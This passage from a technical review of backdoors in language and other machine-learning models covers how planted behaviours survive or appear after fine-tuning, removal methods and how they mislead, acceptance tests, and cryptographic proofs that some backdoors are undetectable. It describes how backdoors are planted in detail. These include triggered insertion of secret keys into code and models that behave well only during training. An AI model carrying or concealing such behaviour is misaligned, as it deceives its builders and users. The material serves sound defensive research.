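| Refuses ordinary requests, Phi-2 | 4.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 21.7% | Not tested |

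The fourth row matters because harmless fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety training even when nobody has tampered with the model. After fine-tuning on code, the unaltered model complied with 42.7% of harmful requests, so the attack accounted for only about half of the altered model's 89.9%. A builder who saw this rise could easily attribute it to normal fine-tuning.

The brand did not appear after fine-tuning on general instructions, probably because that data contains normal answers to similar questions, which directly contradict the behaviour. The attack also depended heavily on the training settings. With the 1-billion-weight Llama and the medical questions, the brand appeared in 43.6% of answers at the standard learning rate, 0.6% at twice that rate, and 4.8% at a fifth of the standard rate. It appeared in 8.8% with an adapter instead of full fine-tuning, and in 0.4% with a simpler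 optimiser than the standard one. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as robust to most choices, which seems too strong given these figures. But an attacker who publishes a popular model needs only some of its users to fine-tune it with suitable settings.

More training did not reliably remove the behaviour once it had appeared. After 10,000 steps, the same model still mentioned the brand in 31.1% of answers when trained on medical data and in 8.2% when trained on mathematics.

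*All-in-One* (2026) found a similar effect in a larger model by accident. The researchers had designed their attack to respond to other changes that users make to models, but they also tested fine-tuning. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text activated a planted backdoor within 100 steps, and it then worked 93% of the time. When they fine-tuned on coding examples instead, the backdoor never worked more than about 14% of the time and had disappeared by step 400. The researchers don't yet know which kinds of data will activate the attack.

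These attacks fit the gradient explanation. A released model can have a high loss on a hidden behaviour, so it does not show the behaviour. If ordinary training steps on clean data happen to lower that loss, they move the model towards the behaviour.

A builder therefore has to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, even if the downloaded weights passed them. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the misbehaviour appeared within a few hundred steps, so a short trial run could expose it before the builder pays for a full one. They also suggest rounding the weights or adding random noise to them as a cheaper way to expose it. These tests would work well for a model that mentions a brand in half of its answers, but the researchers also made a version that mentioned the brand only if the prompt contained a particular keyword. Fine-tuning that version switches on an ordinary backdoor, which a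 tester who doesn't know the keyword could miss both before and after fine-tuning.

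## Removing a backdoor deliberately, and checking that it is gone

Ordinary fine-tuning removes a backdoor only by accident. Methods designed for removal can do better, especially if the builder knows the trigger, perhaps because a scanner detected it or a user found it by chance. The builder can then compare the model's behaviour with and without the trigger and change whatever differs. A builder who doesn't know the trigger has to guess which parts of the model to change.

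### When the trigger is known

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, present NEEDLE, a method that edits the weights directly instead of training the model. They found that a trigger mostly shifts a model's activations in a single direction. If the layers can't write anything in that direction, the trigger should stop working. However, the direction often overlaps with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so simply deleting it makes the model less safe. NEEDLE therefore protects the refusal directions:

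1. Run the model on 100 prompts with and without the trigger, and subtract the average activations at each layer. After a small adjustment and scaling to length 1, the difference is the backdoor direction, b.
2. Compare 100 refusals of harmful requests with 100 answers to such requests, and find the four main directions that separate them.
3. Subtract from b the part that lies along those four directions. Call the remainder u.
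4. Replace each matrix W that writes a layer's output with W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖². Do this for layers 12 to 34 in order, correcting any change in the refusal signals along the way.

bᵀW is the part of the matrix's output that points along b. Because bᵀu equals ‖u‖², bᵀW′ is zero, so the edited matrix has no output along b. Its output along the refusal directions doesn't change because u is perpendicular to them.

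Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on a Gemma and a Qwen model, each with 4 billion weights. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or insert a secret key into code. Two backdoors produced each behaviour, one triggered by a made-up word and the other by a statement of the year. The table shows the average attack success rate over the six backdoors.

| Method | Gemma | Qwen |
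|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the same examples with the trigger added | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% |

NEEDLE lowered the models' general abilities by less than 1% on average. It also cut the success rate of one backdoor in a 12-billion-weight Gemma model from 100% to 0.5%.

The third row understates how well training with the trigger can work. The 100 examples were general instructions, so the models learned to ignore the trigger in ordinary questions but still inserted the key in 84% to 92% of triggered coding tasks. NEEDLE had used coding prompts for that backdoor. A builder who knows the trigger should therefore include it in training examples for every kind of task the model will do.

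NEEDLE did worst on the backdoor that made models refuse ordinary requests. The backdoor still succeeded up to 15.5% of the time, probably because NEEDLE protects the directions that this backdoor uses. Training with the trigger reduced the success rate to 0.5%, but it also increased the share of harmful requests that the models complied with by 12 to 19 percentage points.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, instead train a classifier to give the same answer with and without the trigger. Their method, TICU, makes a triggered copy of each clean input and minimises

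classification loss on the clean input + [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] + 0.1 × [1 − cos(h, h′)] + 0.05 × ‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here p and q are the predicted probabilities for the clean and triggered inputs, and h and h′ are the model's internal representations of them. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero only if they are identical. The last term keeps the weights θ close to their values before the repair, θ₀. If KL(p‖q) for a pair is at most ε, adding the trigger can change the probability of any answer by at most √(ε/2), or 10 percentage points when ε is 0.02. This limit applies only to the inputs and triggers tested.

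The researchers tried 45 combinations of five models, three data sets and three kinds of trigger. For comparison, they retrained each model without any poison. In 30 of the 45, TICU came closer than the best rival method to the retrained model's accuracy on triggered inputs. With Llama 2, film reviews and an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, TICU's accuracy was 79.4% and the retrained model's was 79.0%. But with Mistral, news articles and the same kind of trigger, TICU reached only 46.8%, compared with 78.5% after retraining.

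TICU's triggers came from an automatic search for suspicious training examples, and Chapagain and colleagues note that errors in this search could weaken the repair. A builder who has only the weights can't search the training data, so they would have to find the trigger another way.

### When the trigger is unknown

Pruning removes units that clean training may never change because they are barely active on clean inputs. The builder runs the model on clean data, deletes the least active units until accuracy starts to drop, and then fine-tunes the model to recover the lost accuracy.

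Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested this in *Fine-Pruning* on networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. They also designed an attack to defeat pruning. The attacker prunes the network, trains the backdoor into the remaining units, and puts the deleted units back as decoys. When the defender prunes the network, this removes the decoys first. For the face network, pruning alone did not stop this attack until accuracy on normal images had fallen below 23%. However, the backdoor in this attack shares units with the normal task, so fine-tuning can change it.

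| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, attack with decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, ordinary attack | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Digits, attack with decoys | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, attack with decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

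The combination was at least as good as fine-tuning alone in every row, but it left much of the traffic-sign backdoor intact. Any wrong answer counted as a success for that attack, which made it harder to eliminate. The researchers also warn that an attacker could look for weights that fine-tuning would improve without disturbing the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues prepared backdoors to survive clean training, which suggests that this is possible in language models.

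Pruning a language model could also remove a legitimate ability without lowering the test score. A unit that barely activates on the builder's clean data may be needed for a language or subject missing from that data.

### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked whether removing a known backdoor could also remove unknown ones. They studied six models with 1 to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. The eight backdoors made a model switch to French or German, become positive or negative, repeat one of two fixed sentences, or write entirely in upper or lower case. Each trigger was a different sequence of three rare words.

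To remove one backdoor, the team trained the model for 20 steps on web text, adding that backdoor's trigger to 1% of the examples but leaving the text after it unchanged. This taught the model to ignore the trigger. Training on the same text without triggers left the backdoors intact, so simple forgetting can't explain the results.

In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor hardly affected the French one. The success rates of the fixed-sentence backdoors stayed near 100% when the team removed other kinds of backdoor.

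Bouger and colleagues explain this by how each removal changes the model's internal activity. For the French backdoor, for example, they measured how far each removal shifted every component's activations on inputs with the French trigger. They then added up the differences between those shifts and the shifts from removing the French backdoor itself. The smaller this total, the less of the French backdoor remained. Across all the backdoors, the rank correlation between this total and the remaining success rate averaged 0.93 in the larger Llama model and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order.

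Based on these results, the team proposes that a builder plant backdoors in a suspect model and then remove them, in the hope of removing the attacker's backdoor too. The Gaperon models provide the closest test, because their developers planted the French and German backdoors during the original pretraining and Bouger's team added the others later. In the larger model, removing the later lower-case backdoor weakened both the French and German ones.

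This is encouraging, but there are good reasons not to rely on the treatment:

- Nearly all the triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore three strange words in a row. When the team changed the trigger for positive text to ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on it, though these two backdoors were a poor pair for transfer anyway.
- An attacker's fixed command, such as the one Hu and colleagues planted in their agents, seems more like the resistant fixed sentences than like a change of language.
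- The builder can't measure how close the treatment came to removing an unknown backdoor, because that measurement needs the backdoor's trigger and a copy of the model without the backdoor.

The treatment takes fairly little compute. Planting and removing the backdoors took 70 steps, or about 290 million tokens. But the treatment can damage the model. The larger Qwen model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 70.0% during planting, which the team attributes to the extra training on web text rather than to the backdoors. A builder could reasonably use the treatment as an additional precaution, but it provides no evidence that the model is clean.

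### How a failed removal can look successful

The usual measure of a repair is the attack success rate, but this can be low even if the trigger now causes a different error. A common removal method, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the attacker's answer less likely on triggered inputs. In a classifier, each step lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises the score of every other class in proportion to its current probability, regardless of which class is correct.

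Suppose a model reads an article about sport that contains the trigger. It gives a 90% probability to "world news" (the attacker's chosen label), 7% to "business", 2% to "sport" and 1% to "science". Gradient ascent raises the score for "business" fastest, so the attack success rate may fall to zero while the trigger still produces a wrong answer.

Something similar seems to have happened in one of Chapagain and colleagues' comparisons, which used Llama 2 and film reviews. The attacker wanted negative reviews labelled as positive. By the usual measure, a rival method based on preference training looked much better than TICU, leaving only 6.0% of triggered negative reviews mislabelled, compared with 20.0%. But its accuracy over all triggered reviews was 66.9%. If half the reviews were positive, it labelled only about 40% of those correctly, so the trigger was now pushing reviews towards "negative".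 These figures are averages of three runs that varied a lot. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) lists "rerouting" as a possible outcome when backdoored agents receive further fine-tuning, distinct from erasure, partial survival and persistence, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to classifiers.

Later training can also restore the original behaviour, as it did in the Llama models that had learned to talk like pirates. Kim and colleagues leave this question to future work on NEEDLE, so its low success rates apply only to the models immediately after editing.

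A repair can also pass a backdoor test by ruining the model, since a model that answers at random rarely gives the attacker's answer. The tester therefore also has to check performance on ordinary inputs.

### Comparing the repair with a clean twin

Researchers normally measure the damage from a repair by how much accuracy the backdoored model loses. Because the same repair might damage any model, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, also apply it to a twin model trained the same way but without the poison, or with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. The twin's loss of accuracy is the "tare", a word for the weight of an empty container.

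For one attack on image classifiers, seven repair methods lowered the backdoored models' accuracy by an average of 2.34 percentage points and their twins' by 1.98. For another attack, fine-tuning appeared to improve the backdoored models by 3.1 points, but it also improved the twins by 2.0. The benchmark's settings had left both under-trained, so part of the gain came from finishing their training. After Xu and colleagues corrected one setting, three repair methods that had raised the twins' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points lowered it by 0.78.

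The twin shows how much damage a repair does but can't show whether the backdoor is gone. More worryingly, Xu and colleagues found that the same fine-tuning defence gave very different results on two sets of classifiers with the same kind of backdoor, even with the same learning rate, number of passes and amount of clean data. The mean attack success rate afterwards was 1.5% in the eleven classifiers trained with a public benchmark's recipe, but 36.9% in the eight trained with the researchers' own. The defence brought the rate to 5% or less in all eleven of the first set but only one of the second.

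The benchmark trained its poisoned classifiers for 100 passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.01, while the researchers used 40 passes at 0.1. When they copied the benchmark's recipe, the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning was only 2.0%. When they changed only their own learning rate to 0.01, it was 13.2%. Each of these checks used three classifiers, so the exact cause remains uncertain. Still, a success rate from a published test may be a poor guide to an attacker's backdoor, even if the trigger looks the same, because the builder doesn't know how the attacker trained the model.

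### A short acceptance test

Before accepting a repair, a builder who knows the trigger should do at least four things:

1. Test near misses as well as the exact trigger, such as parts of it, different spellings, neighbouring years and the same words in another position. Compare each answer with the model's answer without the trigger, and investigate any unexplained change, not only the original bad behaviour.
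2. Sample answers repeatedly, with the settings the product will use. Kim and colleagues took one answer per prompt and always chose the most likely next token. If a harmful command has a 30% chance of starting and a safe one has a 70% chance, that method will never show the harmful one.
3. Train the repaired model further on the data the builder plans to use, and repeat the tests. Also give a copy a small number of poisoned examples. If it relearns the backdoor much faster than a clean model does, some of the backdoor probably remains.
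4. Ask someone else to plant harmless backdoors in copies of the model, with triggers, behaviours and training recipes unlike those used to develop the repair method. Fix the method's settings before trying it on these copies.

The number of tests matters because a rare failure can easily go unseen. The limit of about 3/n given earlier for n clean trials is an approximation. If the backdoor works on a share q of triggered inputs, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives the exact limit at 95% confidence:

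q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A result of 0 out of 100 therefore still allows a failure rate of up to 2.95%, and NEEDLE's best results, 0 out of 200, allow up to about 1.5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures in 10,000 triggered uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 300 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 |

A tester needs many different prompts as well as repeated answers. In Hu and colleagues' agents, the rare trigger worked on a small group of prompts and hardly ever on the rest, so repeating one prompt 3,000 times does not count as 3,000 independent trials.

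The builder also has to count failed repairs. A model with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 100 trials. If the builder tries ten different repairs and each leaves the failure rate at 3%, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. So after choosing a repair, the builder should run the whole test again on new prompts.

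## Whether removal can be guaranteed

The acceptance test in the previous section can put an upper bound on how often a known trigger still works, but it can't show that the model has no other backdoor. Cryptographers have studied whether any method could, and their answers depend on exactly what the builder wants to claim.

### Four different claims

| Claim | What the builder could say | What could still be wrong |
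|---|---|---|
| Detection | This model has a backdoor | The builder may not know the trigger or how to remove the backdoor |
| Recovery | This rule decides which inputs are triggers | The behaviour is still in the model |
| Removal | The backdoor no longer works | The builder may have no way to show it |
| Proof | No backdoor is left | Only the assumptions behind the proof |

Detecting tampering, removing a backdoor, and proving that it is gone are separate tasks, and a builder can achieve one without the others. If a file doesn't match its publisher's hash, the builder has detected a change but learned nothing about a backdoor's trigger. A builder who fine-tunes a model for ordinary reasons may remove a backdoor without detecting it, and would have no proof that it was gone.

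Removal is easy to prove for a very small model. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has only 1,048,576 possible input combinations, so a tester can try them all and check every answer against the correct one. A language model has far too many possible prompts for this, so any proof would need another method.

### A trigger that only the attacker can make

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval, such as different final digits in the amount requested.

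The company can do this with a digital signature. It keeps a secret signing key and builds the matching public key into the model. The model treats one part of each application as a message w, one bit y as the answer the applicant wants, and another part s as a possible signature. Its answer is

the answer that y asks for, if s is a valid signature of w and y

the original model's answer, otherwise.

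An ordinary application would almost never contain a valid signature by chance, and nobody can forge one in a reasonable time without the secret key. The bank could therefore test the model on billions of applications and never see it behave differently from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor black-box undetectable. They proved that an attacker can add one to any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

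If the bank inspects the weights, it might notice the part that checks signatures, because the construction does not hide it. The bank would then have detected the backdoor and might be able to remove it. But even with all the weights, it could not produce an application that triggers the backdoor, and seeing other applicants' triggered applications would not help it make a new one.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

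White-box undetectability is a stronger property. It means no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honest one, even with access to all the weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors can be planted in two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer.

One kind uses random Fourier features. The trainer chooses the hidden layer's weights at random and never trains them. Hidden unit i computes

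cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where x is the input, gᵢ is a list of random weights and bᵢ is a random constant. Training sets only how much each unit counts towards the final yes or no.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks a secret list of numbers k and chooses the weights so that gᵢ · k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, so

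cos(2π(gᵢ · (x + k) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Every hidden unit changes sign, and the final answer flips. To anyone who doesn't know k, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart from random numbers would be at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use these problems to design encryption that should resist quantum computers.

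The attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers. The training data and the rest of the program can be exactly what the customer asked for, so a proof of correct training would not expose the backdoor unless it also covered how the trainer generated the random numbers.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with two ordinary Python numerical libraries. In statistical tests, they found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models. Such tests can't confirm the assumption about lattices, but the project shows that the attack needs no specialised cryptographic software.

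A practical weakness of the backdoor is that anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get k, and then use the backdoor too. The proof depends on the hidden weights staying random, but builders of language models train nearly all the weights.

### Training that changes nothing

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can convert a classifier into one that gives exactly the same answers but that gradient training cannot change, so gradient-based training on clean data cannot guarantee removal.

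The conversion puts three copies of the classifier side by side and outputs the majority answer. Suppose all three copies say yes, and a change to one weight makes the first copy say no. The other two still say yes, so the final answer doesn't change. The same is true for every weight, and a small change to the voting step doesn't matter either. The gradient of any loss is therefore zero, and a training step of size η gives

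w − η × 0 = w.

After a million training steps, the network and any backdoor in it are unchanged. A builder would soon notice that training had no effect, so this version is more useful as a proof than as an attack.

The signature backdoor can survive further training. The signature check always fails on clean inputs, so if it is built from suitable units, its gradients are zero and training on those inputs leaves it unchanged, as with the inactive unit described earlier. The rest of the model can still learn normally, so the builder would see the model improve at its task and have no sign that the backdoor was intact.

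These proofs show that clean training is not guaranteed to remove every backdoor, although it removed many of those in the earlier experiments. A careful inspector can also see the signature backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors could also be made to survive gradient training.

### When unlimited computing power does not help

The proofs so far assume that the tester has limited computing time. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) removed this assumption for one class of networks. They used total variation distance to measure how similar backdoored and honest models are. This is the largest difference that any test, however slow, can achieve between the share of backdoored models it flags and the share of honest models it flags.

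The first layer of these networks multiplies a list of n input numbers by a random matrix to get a shorter list of m numbers. The total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses a million numbers into 100, this bound is about 1%, so a scanner that flags 5% of honest models could flag no more than about 6% of backdoored ones.

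To plant the backdoor, the attacker first picks a secret list z in which every entry is +1 or −1, then generates A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

All later layers therefore receive nearly the same numbers for x and x + z, so the attacker can create pairs of different inputs that the model treats as almost identical. In a sensitive system, this could cause false matches or missed detections, which is a different kind of harm from making an agent run a command.

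Honest matrices also have lists of +1s and −1s that they map very close to zero, because there are 2ⁿ possible lists and A compresses each one into only m numbers. Most honest matrices have nearly the same number of these lists, so planting one barely changes the distribution of A. The attacker's advantage is knowing one of them. Inspecting the weights can't establish what someone knows, so even a perfect scanner would have nothing definite to look for.

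Finding such a list afterwards is very hard. Bogdanov and colleagues compared the attacker's pairs with the closest pairs that anyone else could find in a reasonable time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the attacker's are closer by a factor of at least about

2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

again ignoring smaller factors. Here β measures how much the later layers can stretch or shrink distances. If n is 100,000, m is 1,000 and β is 1, the factor is about 10²⁶. The proof allows the weights as many digits as they need, so rounding in the number formats that builders use would probably reduce this a great deal. The 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features gives no such advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs that are at least as good.

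The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses the input, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can't stretch or shrink distances by more than a limited factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

Today's language models do not meet these conditions. Their first layer is a table of token representations that training adjusts, and builders do not normally limit how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances. In networks that do meet the conditions, training the later layers further would not remove the backdoor, because those layers receive almost identical numbers for x and x + z. If a builder trained the first layer as well, the theorem would no longer apply.

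### Extensions to more realistic models

Two 2026 papers try to achieve white-box undetectability in image classifiers that are used in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a weak signal, hidden under random noise, to the last layers of a trained classifier. They tested three kinds of network, including a Vision Transformer. On a standard set of small photographs, the attack worked more than 93% of the time, and the classifiers lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in only some cases.

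Their proof compares the backdoored classifier with a clean one that has the same kind of random noise in its weights. Telling the two apart is as hard as solving sparse PCA, a well-studied statistical problem. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that a clean classifier with this noise is no longer a naturally trained model. The objection seems fair, since an honest supplier would have no reason to add the noise, and a builder who found signs of it could reject the file.

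Eggen and colleagues plant a backdoor by strengthening a direction the classifier has already learned for separating two classes. None of the defences they tried, including fine-pruning, removed the backdoor without making the classifier useless. They conjecture, but do not prove, that nobody can detect the change from the weights.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension to language models by Kalavasis and colleagues. It uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals almost nothing beyond what the program does. The method is far too slow for practical use, and its proof requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs. Also in 2024, Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Eggen and colleagues report that nobody can efficiently find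 a trigger for this backdoor, even with the weights, but that the backdoor is not fully undetectable to someone who has them. A supplier who can write a language model's weights directly could therefore already prevent others from recovering the trigger, though not necessarily from detecting the backdoor.

### What poisoned labels cannot hide

An attacker who can only poison a data set has much less freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that a defender with suitable examples can learn any trigger rule that an attacker can plant by poisoning labels.

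Let V be the secret rule, with V(x) equal to 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker trains a model on a sample S of inputs labelled according to V, so that triggers are paired with the attacker's response and other inputs with normal ones. To predict V for a new input x, anyone can now run the model:

prediction = 1 if the model trained on S gives the attacker's response to x, and 0 otherwise.

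If the backdoor works, these predictions are mostly right, so the attacker's training run has learned the rule V from the labelled examples. A defender with the same number of examples can repeat the run and learn V equally well. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and responds to 1% of other inputs, the defender's version of V will be wrong on at most 5% of inputs.

An attacker therefore can't use labels to plant a rule that is too hard to learn, such as a secure signature check. A defender can relearn any rule planted this way.

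Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one experiment, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In another experiment, whether an input was a trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing, even though the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples. The two sides also did about equally well on three published attacks with subtler triggers, such as a style of writing.

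However, the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which a builder who has just downloaded some weights does not have. These examples might come from an investigation after an attack or from testers who happen to set off the backdoor.

Kaneko also tried using an automatic search for triggers to generate examples from the backdoored model itself. The trigger was now a set of strings that all had to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it usually needed about three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the phrase that the backdoor produced, which a builder normally wouldn't know.

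Kaneko's proof doesn't cover direct changes to the weights, tampering with the random numbers, or training texts designed around a secret, like those in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiment. A builder who receives only finished weights can't tell which method an attacker used, so they can't know whether the proof applies to their model.

Relearning the rule also does not by itself remove the backdoor. The builder could use the rule to block triggered inputs or to make examples for a removal method, but would still have to check the repaired model.

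### When a defender can recognise a trigger

Sometimes it is enough to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest yes-or-no function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker creates a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the honest function on at most a share ε of inputs.
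4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input, or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can win by training fresh functions, each on its own set of random inputs that the suspect function has labelled. If changed answers are rare, most of these training sets will contain none of them. The defender then takes a vote of the fresh functions on the input in question, and rejects the input if the result differs from the suspect function's answer.

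This works if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender wins with probability about 1 − 15dε, which is 98.5% when d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The VC dimension of a large language model is probably in the billions or more, so changed answers would have to be extraordinarily rare for the guarantee to apply. The general method also takes far too long to run, although a fast version exists whenever the class is easy to learn.

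Some classes of model, such as decision trees, allow a much quicker defence. A decision tree runs each input through a series of yes-or-no tests that ends at a leaf, which gives the output. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input goes through 30 or more tests is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. A backdoor that changes the output for very few inputs usually has to be at the end of such a long path, so the defender can reject any input that takes one.

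Christiano and colleagues also proved that no efficient defence exists for general programs of reasonable size if secure obfuscation is possible, as cryptographers widely believe. The attacker can add the wrong answer for the trigger and hide the change by obfuscating the program, so the defender does almost no better than chance. This attacker writes the function directly, so the result is consistent with Kaneko's.

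The game is easier for the defender than real life, because the trigger is chosen at random. Real attackers choose their own trigger, so they could prepare the honest function in advance and make the two cases impossible to tell apart. The researchers were mainly interested in models that might learn by themselves to behave well only during training, and they point out that nothing would make the trigger random in that case either.

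### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares them to hand washing, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The methods work even on undetectable backdoors because they rely on an assumption about the correct answers rather than about the model.

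Suppose the correct answer is known to be a linear function of a single number x between 0 and 20. It happens to be 3x + 2, but the builder doesn't know that. The model is right almost everywhere, but an attacker has made it answer 50 at x = 10, where the correct answer is 32. Instead of asking the model about 10, the builder asks about two random points, say 4 and 7. The model answers 14 and 23. The answer rises by 9 over 3 units, or 3 per unit, so the builder extends the line to x = 10 and gets

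23 + 3 × 3 = 32.

The model could also be wrong at one of the random points. If it is wrong on 1% of inputs, the chance that it is wrong on at least one of the two points is at most 2%. The builder therefore repeats the procedure with new points and takes the median of the results. With five repetitions, at least three would have to be wrong to corrupt the median, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10,000.

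Averaging the model's answers at random points from the entire range is safer than averaging them at points close to 10, because an attacker could corrupt all the points near 10 without lowering the model's average accuracy much.

With n input numbers instead of one, the builder chooses two random points on a line through the input of interest, so that each point alone is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed region. The number of questions doesn't grow with n, but the error does. Guaranteeing an answer within δ requires a model that is already accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For 1,000 input numbers and a δ of $1, that is $0.00005. An attacker can still influence where the answer falls within the $1 margin. A refined version prevents any systematic bias and makes the error grow more slowly, provided the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

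Goldwasser and colleagues extended the method to polynomials, where the error grows much faster. They have another method for functions, such as shallow decision trees, that take yes-or-no inputs and depend mainly on a limited number of simple patterns. The builder finds the important patterns by querying the suspect model, then uses fresh, trusted data to measure how much each one matters. This produces a clean model, so the builder no longer needs the suspect one.

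These function classes are very restrictive. A builder might know that a price is roughly linear in a few measurements, but nobody has a comparable description of the correct continuation of a text or the correct program for a request. The results prove that removal without detection is possible in principle, but they don't include a procedure for cleaning a language model.

### Starting again from random weights

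One method does guarantee the removal of anything stored in the old weights. The builder discards them and trains a new model from fresh random ones:

new weights = Train(random numbers, data, code, hardware).

If none of these four inputs depends on the old weights, nothing in the old weights can affect the result. This holds even for undetectable backdoors, and the builder doesn't need to know whether there was a backdoor. Resetting only some layers doesn't guarantee this, because the remaining layers could still contain a backdoor.

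The old model also must not write, select or grade the new training data, because Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on traits through data that look harmless.

Goldwasser and colleagues note that a defender with enough good data can always train from scratch, so a removal method is useful only if it takes far fewer resources. For a language model the difference is very large, because pretraining uses trillions of tokens and fine-tuning may use only a few thousand examples.

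Starting again doesn't guarantee a clean model either, because the new data, code or machines could introduce a backdoor in any of the ways described earlier.

The random numbers also need protection, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that tampering with them can be enough to plant a backdoor. They suggest that the customer supply the numbers, that the trainer prove they were generated properly, or that several parties generate them together. To generate them together, each party picks a long secret number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are public, the parties reveal their numbers and combine them into a single seed, which is random as long as at least one party was honest. A public program then turns the seed into the starting weights, and anyone can rerun it to check them. For the data, the builder must still rely on the filters and records described earlier, which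 make poison less likely but can't rule it out.

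## Designing the build to tolerate some bad ingredients

Even a builder who trains from scratch has to expect some poison to get past the data filters. Several designs limit how much harm a small amount of poison can do. A few also provide a certificate, a proof that corrupting up to a stated number of training items can't change the model's output.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed a design of this kind for classifiers:

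1. Compute a hash of each training item, and use it to assign the item to one of many separate parts.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give every model the same input and return the answer with the most votes.

A document's hash depends only on that document, so adding or removing one affects only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

Suppose 50 models vote 38 to 12. Each added document can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the margin of 26 by two. Thirteen added documents could produce a 25–25 tie, so the certificate covers 13 added documents if the tie-breaking rule favours the original answer and 12 if it doesn't. It covers only six altered documents, because altering a document can change its hash and so affect two parts.

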